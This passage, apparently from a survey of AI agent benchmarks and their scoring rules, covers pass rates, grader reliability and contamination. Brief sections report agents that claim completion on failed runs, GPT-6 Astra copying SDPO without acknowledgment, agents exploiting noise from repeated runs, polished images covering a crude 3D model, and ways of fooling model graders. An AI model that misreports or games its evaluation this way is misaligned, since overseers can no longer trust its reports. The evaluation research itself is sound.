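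Garre and colleagues report pass@1 under this rule, from up to five attempts per question. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3%, and the median of the 20 models and settings was 19.3%. With only 70 questions, the standard error on the top score could be as large as 5.8 points. The scores are low partly because the question writers started from work that AI models had failed at. However, one lenient rule drops timed-out attempts from the average instead of counting them as failures.

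If every question had the average number of criteria, all equally hard and independent, Gemini 4 Argon's score of 38.3% would correspond to meeting each criterion 92% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of about 10% would correspond to 82%. A nearly fourfold gain in the strict score could reflect a gain of only ten points in the rate of meeting each criterion. These per-criterion rates only illustrate the scale of the difference, since the rubrics range from 3 to 30 criteria and the errors surely cluster.

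### Everyday requests and repeated attempts

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to 100 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or answering an email. The tasks are based on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task gives the agent about 190 files, some of them outdated or misleading. A model grades 90 of the tasks against a rubric, and code checks the other ten. Some of the 721 criteria test correctness and others test safety, for example whether a reply reveals private information. The first version, from November 2026, covered 12 models. The December version covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts.

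The gap between strict and looser scores varies greatly:

| Work | Strict result | Looser result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierChallenge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.6% of tasks pass | Average score of 87.9 out of 100 |
| ShellBench, all attempts | 42.9% pass | 48.3% meet every correctness criterion |
| ShellBench, one task about dinner | 26.0% pass | 97.9% choose the right restaurant |
| GDP.xlsx, GPT-6 Astra on housebound patients | Fail | 4 of 7 criteria met |

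In the December figures, attempts meet all the correctness criteria 48.3% of the time and all the safety criteria 82.9% of the time. If the two were independent, 40.1% of attempts would meet both. The actual rate is 42.9%, so correct answers are a little more likely than others to be safe. Even so, 4,560 correct answers failed on safety.

Koc and colleagues ran each combination of task, model, harness and effort setting three times. At least one attempt passed in 59.9% of these groups, and all three passed in 26.5%. If every attempt had the same 42.9% chance of passing, the figures would be 81% and 8%. The agents are thus fairly consistent, nearly always passing some tasks and nearly always failing others. Still, about a third of the groups had both passes and failures. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, passed 62.5% of single attempts but all three in only 48.8% of groups. Part of this inconsistency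 may come from the grader, which can give different verdicts on similar work.

### Is naming the files part of the work?

Across 77 of the ShellBench tasks, 87 criteria require the answer to name the files the agent relied on. One of these criteria causes most of the failures on the dinner task, in which the agent has to pick a restaurant for four people, two of whom have allergies, and write a short note explaining the choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 met every criterion except the one about naming files. Without that criterion, the pass rate would rise from 26% to 87%.

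There is a good case for requiring the note to cite its sources. The user asked for the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. The 180 files include a saved web page that lists one restaurant as open and a newer email from the restaurant saying it is closed that evening, so citations let the user quickly check that the agent relied on current information. In a financial or medical report, a missing source could make a correct figure unusable.

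The criterion is much more specific than the request. It requires the agent to name five particular records, including the group chat, past receipts and a list of vouchers. An agent that names only four fails, as does one that reached the right decision from fewer records and honestly listed those. Naming a file also doesn't prove that the agent read it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only on this criterion, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. This gap probably reflects how each harness leads the model to write up its answer, rather than how well the model understands restaurant bookings.

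A criterion can reasonably be treated as measuring presentation if correcting a failure on it would not change any decision in the answer and the user could rely on the answer without the correction. Presentation can still be worth scoring when the user has asked for it, but evaluators should then report the pass rate with and without those criteria. On the dinner task, a single strict pass rate does not distinguish agents that chose well but failed on presentation from agents that chose a closed restaurant.

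Criterion labels can mislead in a similar way. In another ShellBench task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a "safety" criterion that requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup. An answer can fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues caution that the 646 failures are not a count of children left without care.

### Weighted trees and partial credit

Some work has so many requirements that a pass that depends on meeting all of them would be useless. In PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues, a rubric has 416 criteria on average. An agent with a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, with independent errors, would meet all 416 in 1.5% of attempts. PaperBench instead arranges the criteria in a tree. The large branches cover the main results of the paper being replicated, and they divide into smaller requirements that end in criteria the grader marks 0 or 1. Each branch's score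 is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the root's score is the final result.

In the main test of early 2025 models, the best agent ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt on each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The o1 agent led in the early hours but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

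The comparison favors the researchers in some respects. Their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over its runs, and they could use AI assistants. But it also shows that 100% is not a realistic human standard for this amount of time. Even the code released with the papers was often incomplete or contained bugs. The 26.6% that o1 scored is nearly two-thirds of what these researchers scored. Without the human baseline, readers could easily take it to mean that o1 had achieved about a quarter of what a competent researcher would.

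A partial-credit score also depends on which kinds of work earn points. PaperBench gives points for writing code that looks right, for running it, and for matching the original paper's results. When Starace and colleagues scored only the code, without running it, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with about 24% on the full benchmark.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) uses a similar tree for written software specifications. The agent receives a design proposal from a project such as Linux or Kubernetes and must find its flaws and suggest revisions. The rubrics come from the public discussions in which the projects' experts reviewed the same proposals. There are 58 tasks with about 30 criteria each. A criterion counts as 1 if the answer satisfies it, 0 if the answer doesn't address it, and −1 if the answer contradicts it.

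Suppose a branch has three criteria with weights 2, 1 and 3. An answer that satisfies the first and third scores (2 + 0 + 3)/6, or 0.83. If it also contradicts the second, it scores (2 − 1 + 3)/6, or 0.67. The penalty discourages agents from listing every flaw they can think of. It cut the score of Grok 4.6 at high effort from 0.304 to 0.223. Suggestions that match nothing in the rubric do not affect the score, because the experts may not have thought of them.

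Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.447, and 35.6% of the criteria were not satisfied by any agent. A score of 1 represents everything that a group of reviewers, 15 on average, agreed on over a long discussion, so a single reviewer would probably not reach it. SLR-Eval presents the results as a large gap between agents and human experts, but it has no baseline for one person working alone. An agent could also lose points for proposing a sound design that differed from the one the project adopted. The graded score is still far more informative than a strict pass, which would probably give every agent zero.

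### How well model graders agree with people

Most of these benchmarks depend on model graders because people are too slow. Grading one PaperBench attempt takes an expert tens of hours, while o3-mini does it for about $66. Three of the benchmarks compared their graders' decisions on individual criteria with those of people:

| Benchmark | Grader | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
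|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | o3-mini | 83% | Not reported |
| ShellBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.9% | Not reported |
| SLR-Eval | One verdict from one of three models | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| SLR-Eval | Majority of nine verdicts from three models | 92.4% and 89.7% with two reviewers | 89.6% |

On SLR-Eval, a model grader agrees with a human reviewer about as often as two reviewers agree with each other. No one could reasonably ask more of a grader, but the reviewers' marks are themselves an imprecise standard. If disagreements were independent, two reviewers who agree on 89.6% of criteria would give identical marks on all 30 in about 4% of cases.

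Graders also have known weaknesses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating their points in different words. Two of the three models tested preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues showed that some graders would accept an answer consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". Narrow criteria and access to the files reduce these risks. A grader that relied on the agent's summary would make many mistakes, since 75.5% of the failed Claude Code runs on *FrontierChallenge* ended with a claim to have finished.

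Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether models favor their own answers. This matters because GPT-5 graded FrontierScience and tied for first, GPT-5.6 Sol graded FrontierChallenge and tied for first, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded ShellBench and came third. SLR-Eval reduces the problem by combining graders from three companies.

### Small grading errors under a strict pass

In a weighted average, a wrong pass on one criterion can offset a wrong fail on another. Under strict scoring, a single wrong fail is enough to fail the whole report. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a report meets, a flawless report with 30 criteria passes only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). If the grader also wrongly passes 15% of unmet criteria, and an agent meets each criterion 97% of the time, the formula for grading errors in the first section shows that the grader passes 95.5% of the agent's criteria.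 If the errors are independent, the agent's measured strict pass rate is then 25%, compared with a true rate of 40%.

In ShellBench, people checked 278 of the grader's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and confirmed 64 of its 80 fails and 186 of its 198 passes. An attempt that fails on a single criterion may therefore have about a 20% chance of being sound. If errors were independent and equally common in good and bad attempts, an attempt that passes eight criteria would have only a 61% chance of having all eight passes confirmed, or (186/198)⁸. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the real figure is probably higher. Koc and colleagues didn't ask people to judge whole attempts, which would have measured it directly.

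People confirmed only 10 of the grader's 17 fails on safety criteria. That sample is very small, but it suggests that some of the 4,560 correct answers that failed only on safety may have been failed wrongly.

Repeating the grading helps if the evaluator combines the verdicts well. Suppose each criterion gets three independent verdicts, each with a 2% chance of wrongly failing it. Taking the majority verdict on each criterion lets a flawless 30-criterion report pass 97% of the time. FrontierChallenge also runs its model grader three times, but it averages the scores and requires at least 99.9 out of 100. If the verdicts are yes or no, one failing verdict out of three on a criterion worth more than 0.3 points fails the whole task. Under this rule, the same flawless report would pass only 16% of the time if the model grader judged all 30 criteria. The real effect is smaller to the extent that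 code checks files and numbers instead.

A majority vote can't correct mistakes that all the graders share. On SLR-Eval, taking nine verdicts instead of one increased agreement with people by only about one point on average. Many of the remaining disagreements probably come from unclear criteria or differences of opinion, which asking more models won't resolve.

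## Paid professional work compared with a human's or accepted by a client

Rubric scores reflect only the qualities that someone thought to list. Two benchmarks from 2025 instead have people compare an AI system's finished work with what a professional produced for the same job. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts say which they prefer. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. Although the two comparisons are similar, the top score in February 2026 was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

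### Experts choosing between deliverables

OpenAI built GDPval around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it chose the mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. This gave 44 occupations, including software developers and real estate brokers.

Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all. They needed four years of experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often some reference files, and the professional's deliverable. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote as a spreadsheet.

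For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the deliverables without being told who had made them. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess the source because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated as good as or better than the professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) lists newer results. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten points if only wins count and by three if ties count too.

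Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. If the AI and the professional were evenly matched, experts answering at random would agree 50% of the time without ties, and 56% if ties were as common as wins and losses. The experts therefore agreed more than they would by chance, but often differed about which of two deliverables was better.

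### Evaluators standing in for a client

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index mostly from work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. These freelancers had worked more than 2,300 hours there on average. The two organizations removed unsuitable projects, such as those that required conversations with the client, which left 240 projects in 23 categories.

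Evaluators see the brief, the input files and both deliverables, and they know which one the professional made. They choose one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work falls short of the professional's, such that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is better overall.

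A project passes if at least two of three evaluators give it the second or third rating. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards.

The best agent in the original test, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), which covered the update in July, puts Fable 5 at 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. With 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 21%.

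Part of the rise comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback, rather than from better models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newest have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that keeps criticizing the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project fails, so two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would still agree 94.2% of the time. This makes the agreement rate hard to compare with GDPval's 71%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

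| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which experts graded 220 | 240 |
| Source | Written by professionals from their own work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Text, documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, designs and other media |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Graders | Three per deliverable, all results averaged | Three per deliverable, majority decides |
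| Time to grade | Over an hour | 11 minutes on average |
| Pass mark | Preferred or tied | As good as the professional's and acceptable to a client |
| Best original result | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Newest top result | 74% | 15.8% |

### Ten budgets under three rules

Suppose ten clients ask for an event budget, and an agent and a professional each prepare one for every client. An expert compares each pair, and the client then tries to use the agent's version without further work.

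| Agent's budgets | Compared with the professional's | Usable as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Two are accurate and clear | Better | Yes |
| One looks excellent, but its total leaves out the venue | Better | No |
| Two are accurate | Tied | Yes |
| Three are accurate but plain | Worse | Yes |
| One lacks a single price | Worse | No |
| One is a file that won't open | Worse | No |

The agent scores 30% if only preferred budgets pass, 50% if ties also pass, and 70% if every usable budget passes. Only four budgets are both usable and at least as good as the professional's, so the agent would score about 40% on the Remote Labor Index. The index's three ratings don't clearly cover the plain budgets, which are acceptable but worse than the professional's.

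In GDPval, usable but inferior work is common. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 48% of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". In the other 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 71% of the losing deliverables and all of the others were usable, about 82% of its work was usable. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because nobody checked whether the winning deliverables were fit for use.

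The choice of rule also changes how much time the AI appears to save. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who lets GPT-5 try once, spends 109 minutes reviewing the result, and redoes the whole job if it isn't good enough. The job takes 404 minutes by hand. If the expert redoes the 61% of jobs that GPT-5 doesn't win, the average time falls to about 360 minutes, a 1.12x speedup. If the expert redoes only the 18% that aren't usable, it falls to about 185 minutes, a 2.2x speedup.

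### Why the headline figures are so far apart

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, while GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%. The models were the same on both, so the gap must come from the pass mark, the jobs or how the agents were run.

The pass mark can explain only a small part of the gap between GPT-5's 39% on GDPval and its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks require the AI to match the professional, and the Remote Labor Index adds that a client must accept the work. If that extra condition explained the whole gap, clients would have to reject 96% of the deliverables that won on GDPval. That is implausible, because experts considered only 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables unfit for use. Majority voting also makes little difference. If each of three graders independently had a 39% chance of passing a deliverable, the majority would pass it 34% of the time.

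The evaluators may also be harsher because they know which work is the AI's. But many of the early failures would have been rejected under either rule. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in the jobs and in how well the agents were equipped for them. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, while most Remote Labor Index projects require visual or audio output. An agent can check a spreadsheet by recalculating it, but to check a 3D model or a game it has to operate specialized software and judge what it sees. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to verify and correct such work. Weak tools contributed, but Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5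 scored only about 4% even after the first major upgrade to the tools.

File format alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.1's GDPval win rates as 14% for plain text, 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint. Plain text is surely not harder to produce than slides. The text tasks come from different occupations, and they have no layout that could impress a grader.

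Task length probably matters less than the average human times suggest, which are about 7 hours for GDPval and 29 for the Remote Labor Index. Win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index stays level or rises slightly with human time. The Center for AI Safety therefore considers METR's time horizon unsuitable for the index's projects. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

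Both benchmarks provide all the information an agent needs, so missing context doesn't explain the gap. Having this information probably makes both scores higher than they would be in an ordinary office. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse.

### What a preference can hide

A preference shows only which of two deliverables a grader liked more, and the better one can still be unusable. Graders can also favor appearance over substance. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and Claude on layout and other visual qualities. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, mainly for formatting problems, raised its win rate by five points.

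Clients care about appearance, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. The danger is that a grader may miss an error or give it too little weight. About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, equal to nearly 2% of all its deliverables, were rated catastrophic, meaning that using them could cause serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis. The rate among its winning deliverables is unknown because the follow-up covered only losses.

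One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Someone comparing only the pictures might have preferred GPT-5.5's to an honest but less polished one.

Asking about acceptance directs evaluators' attention to such faults, but they still have to find them. They spend an average of 11 minutes on each inspection, which is short for a project that took a professional 29 hours. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the risk of missed faults by auditing every AI deliverable that the evaluators pass.

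### How close a rejected project came

In the budget example, the file with one missing price and the file that won't open both fail, though a client could add the missing price in a minute. Some of the software patches that maintainers rejected in METR's study were also close to acceptable.

The Remote Labor Index also has evaluators compare two agents' deliverables and decide which is closer to acceptable. These comparisons produce an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The rating of the professionals' work is fixed at 1,000. In the original test, Manus scored 509 and GPT-5 scored 436, though the number of projects they passed differed by only two. With that gap in ratings, evaluators would judge Manus's work closer to acceptable in about 60% of comparisons with GPT-5's.

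Elo ratings show progress even when nearly every project fails, but a client can't tell from them how much work remains. The judgments behind them are also less consistent. Evaluators agreed on 57% of the three-way choices, compared with 33% by chance, though they chose opposite winners only 6% of the time. A more practical measure would be the time a professional needs to make each rejected deliverable acceptable.

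### Model graders and good-looking work

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI built a grader for GDPval based on GPT-5. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random grading would agree with experts at least 50% of the time, so the grader's improvement over chance is at most about three quarters of the experts'.

The model grader was less reliable at grading work by strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favor their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them, for instance when grading needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

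The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. According to Brand and Burnham, the company originally had Gemini 3 Pro compare models with each other, without any human deliverables. The resulting Elo ratings therefore can't show how often a model matches a professional. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning at least 64% of comparisons.

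A model grader for the Remote Labor Index was much too lenient with new models. The Center for AI Safety adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the grader passed everything that people passed, it passed at least 12% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that people rejected and at least 11% of those from Opus 4.8. The newer models' failures probably look more convincing, and the grader can't use professional software well enough to expose them. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them. But an evaluator who relied on its pass rates would have thought Opus 4.8 could do more than twice as many projects as it could.

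### Criteria based on paid jobs

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at Upwork, use another pass rule for freelance work in *UpBench*. They selected 322 completed fixed-price jobs that clients had paid for. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labeled them critical, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid. Freelancers also graded the AI's work, which passes only if it meets every critical and important criterion. This is less demanding than a strict pass, because work can pass without meeting the optional criteria.

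Claude Sonnet 4 passed 39.8% of the jobs on its first attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. GPT-5's score is more than ten times its 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, although both benchmarks draw on Upwork. Yi and colleagues chose simple, well-defined jobs, which supports the view that the choice of projects matters more than the source or the wording of the pass mark. They also gave the agents the rubric, which a freelancer wouldn't normally have, but the agents had no web access and only basic tools.

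The payment to a person shows that a client wanted the job done, but no client judged the AI's work. The freelancers who wrote the criteria didn't see the original deliverable or the client's messages. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria miss qualities such as taste and polish. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned rubrics for that reason. Yi and colleagues also didn't measure how often two graders agreed.

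In UpBench, agents retried many of their failed jobs after receiving the grader's comments, which raised GPT-5's overall pass rate from 19.6% to 33.5%. Its second attempts succeeded 19% of the time. Yi and colleagues didn't test second attempts without comments, so some of these passes may have come simply from having another try.

### Full credit on Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) try to avoid human grading. Their team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks with help from more than 250 professionals. The tasks cover 55 fields and come from projects the professionals had already completed, such as building 3D models or analyzing medical data. Software usually compares the agent's output with a hidden reference solution, but for some visual work a model grader answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

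Many tasks have a compulsory check followed by a graded score. For example, instructions for a machine tool earn nothing if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part. This prevents an attractive result from making up for a fatal error, but it also obscures how close a failed result came to passing. A task counts as passed only if it earns full credit.

The published results cover about 150 public tasks, in three groups. The best overall agent was GPT-5.5 in Codex:

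| Group | Tasks | Passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 59 | 42.4% | 70.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 20.0% | 36.1% |
| Last-Exam, the hardest | 35 | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| All | 149 | 26.2% | Not reported |

The 8.6% pass rate on the hardest group is three tasks out of 35. Sun and colleagues report an average pass rate below 1% for this group, but the 12 main model and harness combinations in their results average about 3%. They also describe the group as the tasks on which most agents score zero, so the low pass rate is partly due to how they chose the tasks. There is no human baseline, and a professional who used a different valid method might not earn full credit either.

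Newer agents do much better. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on a revised set of 122 tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The revision itself raised scores. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the previous 147 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4% of the new set. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 34.2% to 42.6%.

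Opus 5.5 went from passing about 56 tasks to 53, and GPT-6 Astra from about 50 to 52. Their passes changed little while the number of tasks fell by 25, as would happen if the revision had mainly removed tasks that these agents fail. If those tasks were faulty, the new percentages are fairer, but if they were just difficult, the benchmark has become easier.

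## Research projects judged against unpublished human results

An evaluator can't easily write a rubric for a research question that nobody has answered yet. A published answer can serve as a reference, but agents may find it online or have seen it in training. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using finished papers that are not yet public. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives a paper's central question and writes its own paper without seeing the original. The original authors then grade the agent's paper.

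Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. But agents can produce many papers, so a developer can submit them all and report only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Authors who have spent months on a question are better placed than reviewers to notice that an agent's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence.

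### Two questions and six days

Both papers were NeurIPS submissions. The first is about personas, the stable patterns of behavior in language models. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models become less accurate, without any warning to the user, when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that works without access to the right answers and does not go off for harmless changes in the data.

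The authors wrote the question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, helped set its budget, and then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, with internet access, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing. They had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues extended to six because the agents' own reviews of their drafts were still negative.

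| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

### What the authors objected to

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, so engineering wasn't the problem. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

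David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the agent had hand-picked its main traits. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. The papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

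The agents' logs show how the projects went wrong. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink the research. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

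The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. This doesn't show that it grades well, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The experiment doesn't measure how often the reviewer would reject a good paper.

### What two rejections can support

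Whether the agents passed depends on the pass mark. Both could do the engineering, and both produced minor findings that interested the authors, but neither wrote a paper worth publishing. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median respondent gave the agents a 60% chance of producing something of interest and a 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept.

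Two rejections are hardly evidence against that 30%. An agent with a 30% chance of passing each question would fail both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), and an agent with a 50% chance would fail both a quarter of the time. The low scores are more informative than the verdicts, because a capable but unlucky agent would be more likely to have come close at least once. Another run on the TabPFN question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, had many of the same problems, so OpenClaw is probably not their main cause. The evidence still covers only two questions.

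The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The study has no human control, so nobody knows how Africa and Nguyen would have scored a paper by a competent stranger who had spent six days on the same question. METR's scoring of the evaluations that models designed had no human control either. When METR had maintainers review code, it included human patches, and the maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches.

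*Open-World Evaluations*, which shares several authors with this study, argues for examining a few long, realistic runs in detail. In its experiment, an agent built and released an iPhone app. One such success shows that an agent can do a job, but a few failures don't show that it can't. Detailed review can still help explain the failures, for example by revealing that an agent stopped exploring after five hours, which a score of zero out of two wouldn't show.

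The explanations also depend on judgment. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into their first ideas. Each new question requires an unpublished paper, willing authors and days of reviewing, so the number of cases will probably stay small.

### The share of a human method's gain

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also uses research that the agents haven't seen, but scores the result numerically. The agents had to invent a better method for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The reference was SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's method achieves. The section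 on programming contests calculates the share of the gap closed in the same way, with the specialist model in place of SDPO.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

A verdict of "failed to match the human method" would apply equally to an agent that achieved none of the gain and one that achieved 95% of it. The scores show that neither model came close, and they give later models a baseline to improve on. They also depend heavily on the rules of comparison. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, which reduced the figure to 15%.

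Small percentages can also come from luck. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. If SDPO improves a test score by 5 points and identical runs vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five runs will be about 0.58 points above average. An agent could then appear to achieve 12% of SDPO's gain without inventing anything. Owen and Bye excluded improvements of this kind. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

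Even after these corrections, the 15% figure measures the relative size of Sol's gain, not how inventive it was. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying older methods, so a reviewer looking for a new idea might have given it no credit. The comparison also covers only one human method, an even smaller sample than the two shadow evaluations.

### Newer models that knew the method

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't acknowledge this, though it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments.

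Much of the rise in these scores came from models remembering the answer, so a chart of the scores over time would overstate how much models have improved at invention. For models trained on the reference paper, the test mainly measures how well they can carry out a known idea. A fair test of invention needs a new reference paper whenever the old one appears in the models' training data.

The contaminated runs are still useful because even the models in those runs didn't match SDPO's published result, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. Some of the original shortfall may therefore come from poor execution rather than a lack of ideas. To separate the two, Epoch AI could give human researchers the paper and the same computing budget. They might fall short too, as the researchers who reproduced papers for PaperBench did.

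### Beating the best of about three experts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, judge AI research much more favorably. They tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI development tasks. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one GPU. Human experts had the same coding agent and budget, but were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

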